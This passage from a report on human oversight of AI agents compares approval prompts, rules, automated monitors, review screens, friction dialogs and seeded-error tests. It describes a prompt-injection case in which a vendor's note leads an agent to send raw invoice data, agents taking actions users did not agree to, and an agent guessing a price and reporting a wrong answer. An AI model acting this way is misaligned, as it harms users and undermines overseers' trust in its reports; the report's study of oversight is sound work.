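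The rules did little because 114 of the 140 were "ask", which sent most of the overreaching actions back to the participants. They approved 67% of the ones they saw, while the group asked about every action approved only 40% of the same actions. People who expected to refuse may have chosen "never", which would leave their refusals out of the 67%. This explains only part of the gap, because 60% of overreaching actions still went ahead even if every action blocked by a "never" rule is counted as a refusal.

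Fewer prompts didn't make people stricter. This doesn't contradict Turan's model, because 18 prompts in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone. But it is evidence against the idea that people will refuse more simply because a system prompts them less often. Perhaps participants who had written rules felt they were already protected, though we can't tell from Yan's data. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

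People also sometimes changed their minds when they faced a concrete case. Before the simulated day, some participants had said that the assistant should never take a particular action. When they were later asked to approve that action under an "ask" rule, they did so in 24 of 56 cases. But "never" rules also blocked 11 necessary actions, because categories such as spending covered both wanted and unwanted purchases. No task in the simulation required access to private information, so a "never" rule for it would not have blocked any necessary actions, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose one.

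Yan assigned the first participants at random, then recruited more people only for the group with rules, which had ended up small. These later recruits don't explain the result, because the rules did even worse among the 94 people in the original random sample, blocking 25 points less than requiring approval for every action.

In the AI review group, the model sent participants all seven overreaching actions and three of the 11 actions the user needed. A person approved every overreaching action that went ahead. If the model had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all seven, but also the three necessary ones. Anthropic tries to avoid choosing between asking a person and blocking necessary actions by letting the agent look for another way. This works better for a coding agent, which can often reach the same result with a safer command, than for an assistant that must either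 buy something or not.

### Where to pause a long task

For tasks with many small steps, designers must decide when a person should check the work so far. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise agents on jobs such as booking travel and editing images. Most looked at the result and, if something was wrong, went back through the steps from the beginning, told the agent how to correct the first mistake, and waited while it redid everything from that point.

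The researchers then built a model that places checks to minimise the total time. If each step is right with probability *p*, a run of *n* steps contains no mistake with probability *p*ⁿ. The model assumes that after one mistake, all later work is wrong. For each possible gap between checks, it adds up

- the time to look at the result,
- the time to find the first mistake, if there is one,
- the time to redo the work from that mistake onwards, and
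- the expected time for the rest of the task.

It works backwards from the last step and picks the next check that gives the shortest expected total from each point.

In a simplified example, an agent takes ten steps of 20 seconds each, and a check takes the user 10 seconds. If the agent makes a mistake in step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo nine steps. An earlier check after step 5 leaves only four to redo, which saves 100 seconds. If the mistake comes in step 9, the earlier check saves no work. Leaving aside the time to find mistakes, the earlier check saves time on average if the chance of a mistake in the first five steps is above 10%, or about 2% per step.

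More accurate agents therefore need fewer checks. Under the model, one 16-step task should be checked after nearly every step if the agent gets 70% or fewer of the steps right, but only once, at the end, if it gets 99% right.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with intermediate checks and 265 seconds with one check at the end, a saving of 13.5%. The saving was about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower. Participants spent 38% less time on each intermediate check because they only had to consider the most recent steps. 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks.

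These totals include the agent's working time, which made up 78% of the average. Participants spent more time on checks and less on tracing mistakes, so the study doesn't show that their own workload fell. Six of every seven tasks contained a deliberate mistake, so the savings would be smaller with an agent that usually gets everything right.

The schedule saves time but isn't designed to prevent harm. It relies on people noticing mistakes when they look at the work, but in the earlier observations they missed one in 5 of 40 tasks. It also treats every mistake as if the agent could fix it by redoing the work. Even at 99% reliability per step, about 15% of 16-step tasks contain a mistake, and a single check at the end comes too late if one of those steps sent a payment to the wrong account. Zhou and colleagues suggest making checks mandatory before high-stakes actions, however reliable the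 agent is.

### What each option asks and what it lets through

The figures below come from different tasks and can't be ranked against each other, except for the three rows from Yan's study.

| Option | What people still have to do | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action (Yan) | Answer 18 prompts in a simulated day | 40% of overreaching actions |
| AI review that sends doubtful actions to the user (Yan) | Answer 10 prompts | 46% of overreaching actions |
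| Rules written in advance (Yan) | Write 4 rules and answer 10.9 prompts | 60% of overreaching actions |
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | Step in after repeated blocks or when the agent asks | 17% of 52 real overreaching actions |
| Sandbox (Anthropic) | Decide on access outside the boundary, with 84% fewer prompts | Any harm possible inside the boundary |
| Staged changes with undo (Zhong and colleagues) | Answer 0.4 prompts per task and review the changes at the end | Damage the user accepts at the end, and secrets the user lets the agent read |
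| Checks during a long task (Zhou and colleagues) | Look at the work at a few chosen points | Irreversible harm between checks |

The options work better together because they fail in different ways. A sandbox limits where an agent can do damage, and undo repairs much of the damage it can still do there. Neither helps with email if the user wants the agent to be able to send it, because the sandbox has to allow it and nobody can unsend it. Automated review can stop some of these actions, but most of its misses came from misjudging what the user had agreed to, which the user knows better than any classifier. The most useful decisions to send to a person are therefore those that can't be undone and depend on what the person wanted.

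Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day. Of these, 120 are reads and searches, which need no approval. Another 60 change files, and the user reviews these together at the end. The remaining 20 affect something outside the project. Automated review handles 15 of them, and 5 go to the user. One person can probably give five decisions proper attention. If the same person supervises ten such agents, they face 50 decisions a day, along with ten sets of changed files. Under Turan's formula, a person with a capacity of 25 would stop 87% of the harmful actions among the 50, and two such people would stop them all.

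## Making each check easier to do properly

A reviewer who makes only five decisions a day can still approve a harmful action if the screen doesn't show what makes it harmful. *Friction* is the time and effort a review step takes and the interruption it causes. Designers can improve a check by reducing the friction of examining an action properly or by adding friction to careless approval.

### Four screens for the same request

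Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that sending the file would break their rule.

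*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on requests like this one. The 80 volunteers, 20 per screen, each made 12 decisions, for 960 in all. Half of the requests broke the user's rules.

The simplest screen briefly described the action. Another added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The last screen presented the same facts as the log but organised them around the action's consequence. It quoted the user's restriction at the top, and just above the buttons it stated that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Reviewers could open the log entries behind that statement. The screen didn't show whether the action broke the restriction.

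| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median seconds per decision | Minutes for 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 | 27 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 | 39 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 | 64 |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 | 55 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Organising the facts seems to have helped further, but that is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the organised screen than with the log (95% interval: 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). The evidence was clearer that the organised screen sped up decisions, by about five seconds each.

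Reviewers with more information also refused more legitimate requests, so they may have approved fewer unsafe ones partly because they were more willing to refuse anything. The signal-detection measures used earlier for rare errors can roughly separate this effect from better judgement. If people with the bare prompt had refused as many legitimate requests as people with the organised screen did, but had been no better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, they would have approved about 43% of the unsafe requests. Greater willingness to refuse therefore accounts for about 12 of the 31 percentage points separating the two screens in unsafe approvals, and better judgement accounts for the other 19 or so.

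The last column of the table multiplies the median by 100, so it is only approximate. A reviewer with 100 decisions a day would spend 37 more minutes with the log than with the bare prompt, or 28 more with the organised screen. If one request in 100 is unsafe, the reviewer would stop about 0.31 more unsafe requests a day with the organised screen than with the bare prompt, so each additional one stopped takes about 90 minutes of extra review. If one in ten is unsafe, it takes about nine minutes. For someone with five decisions a day, the organised screen adds less than a minute and a half a day.

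The extra checks also felt like more work: people rated the two fullest screens at 43 and 44 on a 100-point workload scale, compared with 27 for the bare prompt. Sessions lasted only about 20 minutes, and someone reviewing requests all afternoon might start skimming. Half of the requests were unsafe, so volunteers also had far more reason to read closely than most reviewers do. All four catch rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, and it isn't clear whether the differences between the screens would remain. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory because they didn't preregister it.

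The organised screen didn't help with the most complicated cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how a file passed through three others on its way to the auditor.

A statement of consequences can also be wrong. The volunteers saw correct statements, but a working product would have to produce them with software that traces where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues built such a monitor, and in a separate test it raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations. A reviewer who has learned to rely on the statement could easily approve the other 13. When the researchers let the monitor block actions on its own, the number of harmful actions that went through fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another, and each agent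 completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. They suggest letting the monitor decide clear cases and send people the ones where it lacks evidence, with the missing evidence identified on the screen.

### Quicker checks and false confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) also tried to make checking easier in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, with a less reassuring result. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its steps as text and screenshots. In a first study, 12 people used it for tasks such as working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it guessed, and only three of the six users noticed.

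The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the three designs, so the comparison is loose. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website even when the mistake lies in what it read there.

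In the final study, twelve new participants judged answers with both the original screen and a new one that linked the list of requirements to the full record of steps.

| | Original screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Seconds taken when people caught a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

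The gain in accuracy is two judgements out of 48, both about correct answers. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either screen. They caught wrong answers faster with the new screen, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the answer was right. With 12 participants, all of these differences are imprecise, and even the rise in confidence is only just distinguishable from zero.

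Green ticks may have caused some of that confidence. The new screen marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and based the marks on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had checked something, the reviewer saw a tick. Hossain and colleagues' screen drew on a separate record of what the agent had done and left the verdict to the reviewer. Its users' confidence matched their accuracy better than log users' confidence did. This difference in design could plausibly explain the different results, but the tasks differed too, and nobody has yet tested whether Hossain and colleagues' volunteers would catch a false statement of consequences. The researchers call for that experiment.

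Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how well they have checked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents on several tasks. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although the share of defects they detected varied substantially. They tried to check by running tests and inspecting outputs, but they didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. A screen could have helped them by showing what evidence would settle the question. For the aquarium task, it could show that the agent never found a child's price, with a link to the page that lists one.

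### Dialogs that force a look

Adding friction is an older idea. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested dialogs that kept the risky button disabled until the user had waited or done something. In one, the important text appeared gradually, and in others, users had to sweep the mouse across it or retype it.

One of their experiments showed people a fake installation request from "Miicr0s0ft" instead of Microsoft. The researchers compared installations from each publisher, because a dialog that merely annoys people would reduce both. Most of the dialogs that forced a pause or action reduced suspicious installations more than harmless ones, relative to a plain dialog. In a smaller experiment with requests for access to files, lengthening a delay from five seconds to ten brought no clear benefit, because people granted fewer harmless requests as well as fewer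 dangerous ones.

The habituation test mentioned earlier also included five of the dialogs that forced a pause or an action. Only 14% of people with a plain dialog immediately noticed that its message had changed, but between 44% and 74% noticed the change with these five. Typing out the text worked best. People with the plain dialog had seen it more often because they could dismiss it faster, but limiting them to the same 22 repetitions made no difference. Bright, high-contrast lettering had done well with people seeing it for the first time, but after many repetitions it did little better than plain text.

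A year later, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?*, varied how often people saw each dialog before its text changed. More repetition reduced the share of people who noticed the change with the plain dialog and with some of the delaying designs. Repetition made no difference with the two designs that forced people to interact with the changed text itself. Retyping a name requires reading it, whereas people can look away during a five-second delay.

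The sweeping motion took people a median of 37 seconds the first time and less than five once they had learned it. It still added three or four seconds to each dialog, or about five minutes a day for a developer who gets 80 prompts. These experiments also used a dull repetitive task, in which noticing the new message let people finish early. A developer in the middle of other work may be less alert.

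Friction such as retyping can make an inattentive reviewer look at the text, but it helps only if the text contains the information that matters. Someone who has to type the name of a database before deleting it may realise that it is the live one, but retyping `python3 setup.py` doesn't show a reviewer what the script does.

*Improving SSL Warnings* (2015) describes how Google redesigned Chrome's warning that it couldn't verify a site's identity, which about 70% of users had clicked through in the browser-warning study discussed earlier. SecurityWeek reported that the new version emphasized a "Back to safety" button and hid the link for proceeding under "Advanced". In a controlled experiment, the share of users who turned back rose from 31% to 58%. The researchers had also removed technical terms and shortened the text, but people understood the new warning hardly any better than the old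 one. In slides about the project, Felt concluded that a design favoring one choice works where text fails.

An employer could do the same to a review screen by making "reject" the large button and hiding "approve". This would probably raise the catch rate, but by pushing reviewers towards rejection regardless of the output. That makes sense for a browser warning, because turning back from a harmless website is usually a minor inconvenience, but less so when 97 of 100 outputs are fine and each wrong rejection means more work for someone. A design that favours rejection suits the few kinds of action where a wrong approval is far worse than a wrong rejection.

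### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

To counter automation bias, *cognitive forcing* makes people think about a question before they can accept a machine's answer, typically by requiring them to record their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that it could reduce overreliance on AI, and designers of review steps have often recommended it since.

A trial published in November 2026 had a less encouraging result. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. All the participants learned at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy during the trial fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50%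 and finally 0%.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The others listened, gave their own answer and stated how confident they were. They then saw the recommendation and could change their minds.

Forcing participants to answer before they saw the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time (125 of 240 answers), compared with 65% (155 of 240) for those who saw the AI's answer first. Individual scores varied widely, and a rough calculation from the published figures puts the gap between 2 points in favour of forcing and 27 points against it. The two groups' results did change in significantly different ways over the whole trial. This is not enough to conclude that forcing makes doctors worse, but there is no sign here that it protects them.

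The participants who answered first had their own opinions. Their unaided answers stayed about equally accurate throughout the trial, and from the second block onwards they were more accurate than the answers people gave with the AI's help. So some of these participants must have replaced right answers with the AI's wrong ones.

Given what they knew, this was fairly reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right about 75% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the doctor should expect the AI to be right eight times out of nine. A doctor who has committed to an answer still has to decide whom to believe, and participants had only the 96% figure to go on. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less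 reliable.

In the final block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched each recording with its picture of the sound, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong. This may have confused people about the heart sounds, so the block's results don't isolate the effect of a failing AI. An AI that is always wrong is also rare, and a slight rise in errors would be harder to notice.

Breast screening gives some reason to keep trying this approach. As described earlier, readers rely less heavily on a program's marks when the marks appear after they have made an initial decision. The results may differ because a mark on a mammogram shows the reader where to look again, while the heart-sound AI only gave the label "normal" or "abnormal", so a doctor had nothing new to listen for the second time. Forcing might work better if the AI pointed to its evidence, but the trial didn't test this.

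Recording people's answers first may also be more useful to a hospital than to the individual doctor. If a doctor is right 75% of the time, and we again assume that the doctor and the AI make mistakes independently, an AI that is 90% accurate would disagree with the doctor on about 30% of recordings. If the AI's accuracy fell to zero, they would disagree on 75%. A single disagreement doesn't show who is wrong, but a hospital would know to investigate if the rate doubled within a week. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect a failing system.

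### Breaks, rotations and separate roles

How an employer organises the job also affects how hard it is to check outputs properly. Mitchell and colleagues propose measures for developers of AI agents and for organisations that use them. They base these on research in other kinds of work and report no experiments. The table lists some of the proposals alongside relevant tests.

| Proposal | Evidence |
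|---|---|
| Record an answer before seeing the AI's | Tested with AI: no improvement in the heart-sound trial |
| Require explicit verification before a consequential action | Tested with AI: reviewers stopped 45% to 76% of unsafe requests, depending on the screen |
| Enforce breaks | Tested without AI: a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's clock experiments |
| Divide long or high-stakes reviews into shifts | Simulated only: two reviewers stopped 87% of the danger in Turan's model, where one stopped 56% |
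| Rotate people between tasks, or between work with and without AI | Mitchell and colleagues report no trial |
| Keep the reviewer separate from whoever benefits from approval | Mitchell and colleagues report no trial |
| Remove output targets and reward careful review | Partly tested: a bonus for accuracy didn't help AI raters, but removing targets is a different measure |

Rotation gives reviewers a rest from a monotonous task, and including regular work without AI maintains the skills they need to judge what the AI produces. It also has a drawback that the proposal doesn't address. A reviewer who moves from insurance claims to complaints every two hours has to learn what errors look like in both, and may be slower at each. An employer with several teams could test the effect of rotation by rotating only some of them and comparing how many planted errors each team catches.

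Separating roles is harder with AI agents than in most offices, because the person who approves an agent's actions is usually waiting for the result and so has a reason to approve quickly. A colleague would have less reason to rush but would also know less about what the user wanted, which is what the automated checks described earlier most often got wrong. A screen that quotes the user's original restrictions, as Hossain and colleagues' does, would give the colleague some of that knowledge. But having a colleague approve every command would make the agent very slow, so separation is more practical for finished work or for a few serious actions.

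Removing output targets does little if other duties then fill the time. If the earlier argument about working hours is right, the employer would also need to reserve hours for checking. The evidence is indirect, since it comes mostly from people explaining why they break security rules.

Reviewers' own accounts suggest that what they are asked to do matters too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or make sure that borderline cases were fair. They also wanted to know clearly what they were responsible for. The researchers didn't measure how many marking errors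 each approach caught, so the preferred approaches may have been more pleasant without being more effective. But someone who does this every week is more likely to keep up a task that seems worth doing.

### When added friction earns its cost

The break-even formula for a single check also works for friction. An added step is worth having if

*p* × (rise in the catch rate) × *L* > added time per output

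where *p* is again the error rate and *L* is the loss from a missed error, this time to the organisation as a whole.

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and users must sweep the mouse across the text of every command before approving it. At 3.5 seconds each, this takes 58 minutes per 1,000 commands. If sweeping raised the catch rate from 14% to 58%, as it did the share of people who noticed the changed message, stopping each additional dangerous command would take about 2.2 hours of sweeping. That is a small amount of time if the command would have wiped a customer database, but a large amount if it would have deleted a folder that has a backup.

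Now suppose software picks out the riskiest 50 of the 1,000 commands, and these contain 90% of the danger. Requiring the sweep only for those 50 takes about three minutes in total, or about seven minutes for each additional dangerous command stopped. Reviewers would also encounter the sweep less often, which should slow habituation. Both figures are optimistic, because noticing a changed message is easier than recognising a dangerous command.

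The formula leaves out two problems with tedious checks. People refuse some good outputs when approving becomes tedious, as they did with the longer delay, so tests of a new step should count the harmless requests it blocks as well as the harmful ones. Reviewers can also avoid a tedious step altogether, as most Claude Code users have at some point done with prompts that needed only a keypress. Typing a database's name before an agent deletes it is a small burden for a developer who does it once a month. If developers had to type a file's name before every edit, they would probably look for the setting that turns the check off.

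## Testing whether reviewers are still checking

A team that makes developers type a database's name before deleting it will want to know whether the developers now check more carefully. Most teams already record approval rates, time on screen and signatures, but all three can look normal when nobody is checking. These records are more useful when a manager compares them between reviewers or over a shift.

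### What ordinary records can reveal

An approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many outputs contain errors, but reviewers' rates can be compared with each other if the system assigns outputs at random. Suppose ten reviewers each get 500 outputs in a month, and nine of them approve about 94% while the tenth approves 99%. All ten had a similar mix, so either the tenth is missing errors or the others are rejecting good work. Rechecking a sample of the others' rejections would show which. Similarly, if outputs arrive in random order and a reviewer's approval rate rises from 94% in the first hour to 99% in the last, the reviewer's standards have probably changed.

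A very short time on screen can rule out a proper check, as with Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim, but a long time proves little because the reviewer may have left the page open while doing something else. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants caught and fixed 28 of 71 planted defects that had passed the visible tests. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on those tasks and 5.8 minutes on the ones where they missed the defect, although some of the extra time went into repairing the code. They also spent 62% of the time without typing when they succeeded, compared with 43% when they failed. Software that treats keystrokes as a sign of diligence could therefore rank reviewers who miss defects above those who catch them.

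Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for changes in how a reviewer works. Attention may be slipping if review times fall while approvals stay constant, if complicated outputs take no longer than simple ones, or if the reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. Practice can also make people faster, so these signs are reasons to investigate but don't prove carelessness.

A signature shows who accepted responsibility for a report, but not whether anyone read it. Its timestamp can expose impossibly fast reviews, such as 50 long reports signed within a minute. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed code changes in 2,135 public repositories. Among changes with no detected AI use, the share that got a human review stayed at about 80% between early 2024 and June 2026, while reviewers' comments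 per thousand lines fell by more than half. Longer changes may need fewer comments per line, but a manager who tracked only the share reviewed would have missed the drop.

### Planting errors step by step

None of these records gives the catch rate, but a team can measure it with seeded errors. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, treats human review as a control whose effectiveness needs direct testing. Such tests seem to be rare. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers have planted failures to probe AI companies' automated monitors, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them. Clinical laboratories in the United States, by contrast, must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples.

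The team first has to choose realistic mistakes, preferably ones the AI system has made before. One defect in *Looks Fine to Me* made a billing program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal it, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Participants fixed this defect, the easiest in the study, 75% of the time, and the hardest 8% of the time. If a team planted equal numbers of errors as easy and as hard as these, its catch rate would be about 42%. If 80% were the easy kind, the rate would be about 62% with no change in the reviewers. The team should therefore keep the mix constant. It should also have an experienced colleague with plenty of time confirm that each error can be found.

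Next, the team inserts the errors into copies of ordinary outputs and places those copies at random points in the reviewers' queue, including late in the shift. The team has to put them directly into that queue, after any automated monitoring. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal AI activity a week, and people review about 50. An error planted before the monitors would almost never reach a person, so the result would mainly measure the software.

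Reviewers should know that some outputs contain planted errors, but not which ones. The system must also stop every planted error from taking effect, whatever the reviewer decides. For example, it can keep a hidden list of altered outputs and discard them after the decision, so that an altered medical note never enters the patient's record.

Reviewers should get feedback promptly, and anyone who missed a planted error should be shown it. A reviewer who catches one should also check the unaltered output, which may contain a real error. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, though practice may explain part of the improvement. The effect of a single warning may be brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct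 task came in between, and those 11 cases involved only six people.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break, a move to other work or retraining. A break takes little time, but retraining after every miss would be excessive, since even a reviewer who catches 70% of errors would be retrained after about three in ten tests.

### What airports have learned

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. *Threat image projection* inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake item.

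*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system was set to put fake threats in 2.9% of bags, and screeners knew it was monitoring them. To see whether the scores predicted performance with real objects, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

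Airport screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests, a smaller share than of the projected fake threats. A screener who spots 90% of fake threats may therefore not spot 90% of real ones. Scores on fake threats are more useful for comparing screeners or tracking a group over time.

Even a trend in scores can be misleading. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, which could mean screeners improved or had learned to recognise the stored images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The study had no comparison group without projected threats, so it can't show whether the system made screeners better. The laboratory experiments described earlier, in which extra targets reduced misses, are better evidence that projecting threats helps.

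The airport's data also left out false alarms, because the system didn't separate mistaken suspicions of a threat from bags rejected for other reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid. Screeners who see threats only as projected images may also assume a bag is safe when the system reports no fake. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping covert tests as well. A team reviewing AI outputs should make clear to reviewers that "this was not a test" means they may have found a real error.

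### How precise is a catch rate?

If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 seeded errors, the measured catch rate is 70%. The 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.127

or 13 percentage points, so the reviewer's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. If the same reviewer catches 28 of the next 50, the fall to 56% could still be chance.

Few reviewers would see 50 planted errors in a month. The reviewer described earlier, who has time for 22 proper checks a day, gets through 440 outputs in 20 working days. If 1 in 20 of those has a planted error, the reviewer sees 22.

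| Seeded errors | Margin around a 70% catch rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | ±19 points | One reviewer, one month |
| 50 | ±13 points | One reviewer, just over two months |
| 220 | ±6 points | Ten reviewers, one month |
| 323 | ±5 points | Ten reviewers, about six weeks |

The last two rows assume that reviewers see different errors. If all ten see the same 22, the margin is wider, because a month with unusually hard errors lowers everyone's score.

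Comparing individual screeners takes even more data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression, and took about 100 tests per screener when average scores were below 90%. Decisions with consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining, require at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average. At 22 tests a month, a reviewer of AI outputs would need nearly ten months to complete that many. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), had already advised airports to pool data and use a large, representative set of threats.

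A pooled catch rate also helps a team estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 14 real errors in a month and 70% of the seeded ones, about 20 real errors probably arrived and 6 got through. This works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

### What seeding does to the odds and the workload

Suppose 1% of real outputs are wrong and the team plants an error in 1 output in 20. Out of 100 outputs, 5 contain a planted error and about 1 contains a real one, so the error rate the reviewer sees rises to about 6%. That is just above the 5.6% break-even rate for checking in the earlier example.

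But the example assumed that a reviewer lost 120 minutes by missing an error. A reviewer would have to lose about 110 minutes by missing a planted error for the check to be worth doing. If they lose only ten minutes going over the mistake, a four-minute check is worth about one minute to them. Seeding may still work if people enjoy catching errors or dislike missing them, but a purely self-interested reviewer would need a larger reward or penalty.

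Seeding should also counter the low-prevalence effect, mainly by making reviewers more willing to reject. The earlier model reviewer had a sensitivity of 2 and treated a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If this reviewer responds fully to the new error rate, the catch rate rises from 58% to 87%, but wrong rejections also rise from 36 to about 187 per 1,000 real outputs. Each extra real error caught then comes with roughly 50 extra wrong rejections, which is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 50 times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

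Five planted errors for every 95 real outputs add only about 5% to the reading, or a little over four minutes a day for the reviewer with 90 minutes. Preparing the errors takes longer, because 22 errors at 15 minutes each take five and a half hours. Several reviewers can share a set, but the results are then less precise and colleagues may warn each other.

### Asking people to explain what they approved

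Seeded errors show whether a reviewer notices a particular mistake. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a different test for companies developing the most advanced AI. In a *comprehension audit*, an independent auditor asks staff to explain AI-written work they directed and accepted, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models.

The auditor studies the work before telling the team, then calls a meeting at short notice so people have little time to cram. The staff responsible spend up to about 90 minutes explaining what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions. Each important part must have at least one person who can explain it. Nobody has to explain an AI model's behavior beyond what the field understands.

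The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause releases that depend on the work until the team has fixed the gap. Staff can appeal, and a fail shouldn't affect their performance reviews.

In a fictional example, a team has built a program that tests versions of an AI model and automatically promotes the best one. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and a person reviewed every change. The team's leader describes the design well and says the program excludes test runs that stop early. When the auditor asks to see the code that does this, a colleague finds that the program fills in those runs' missing results with the median of the completed runs. Nobody knows whether it has ever promoted a model because of those filled-in results, so the team fails the audit.

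A pass doesn't show that the work is correct. In a second example, an engineer repeats a suspicious test, gets a normal result and omits the first result without good reason. The team still passes because it understands what it did, but the auditor recommends more rigorous analysis.

No company has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of the work would fail. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 52 hours per audit, not counting the auditors' introduction to the company. If the auditors found no gaps, they couldn't tell whether staff understood everything or the audit was too weak. Audits this long suit a few important pieces of work, while seeded errors can cover routine decisions.

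### Objections to planted errors

Artificial errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested this with 83 professional screeners and 600 airport images. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle. Poor alignment made threats easier to find, but the effect was small. The researchers estimate that screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of projected threats, instead of 11.7%, if no images had been poorly aligned.

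Placing threats inside bags instead of among loose items in a tray made flaws much rarer. For AI outputs, the equivalent is to plant errors in ordinary, full-length drafts and change every passage that should agree with them. If a planted error changes a dose in one sentence but leaves the right dose in the next, the contradiction may reveal the error.

A team can also compare how often reviewers catch seeded errors and real ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording the defects that companies later discover in AI-written work, along with the human review that work received. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of seeded errors and 14 real ones, but 14 more real errors are found later. Reviewers then caught at most 50% of the real errors, so the seeded ones were too easy.

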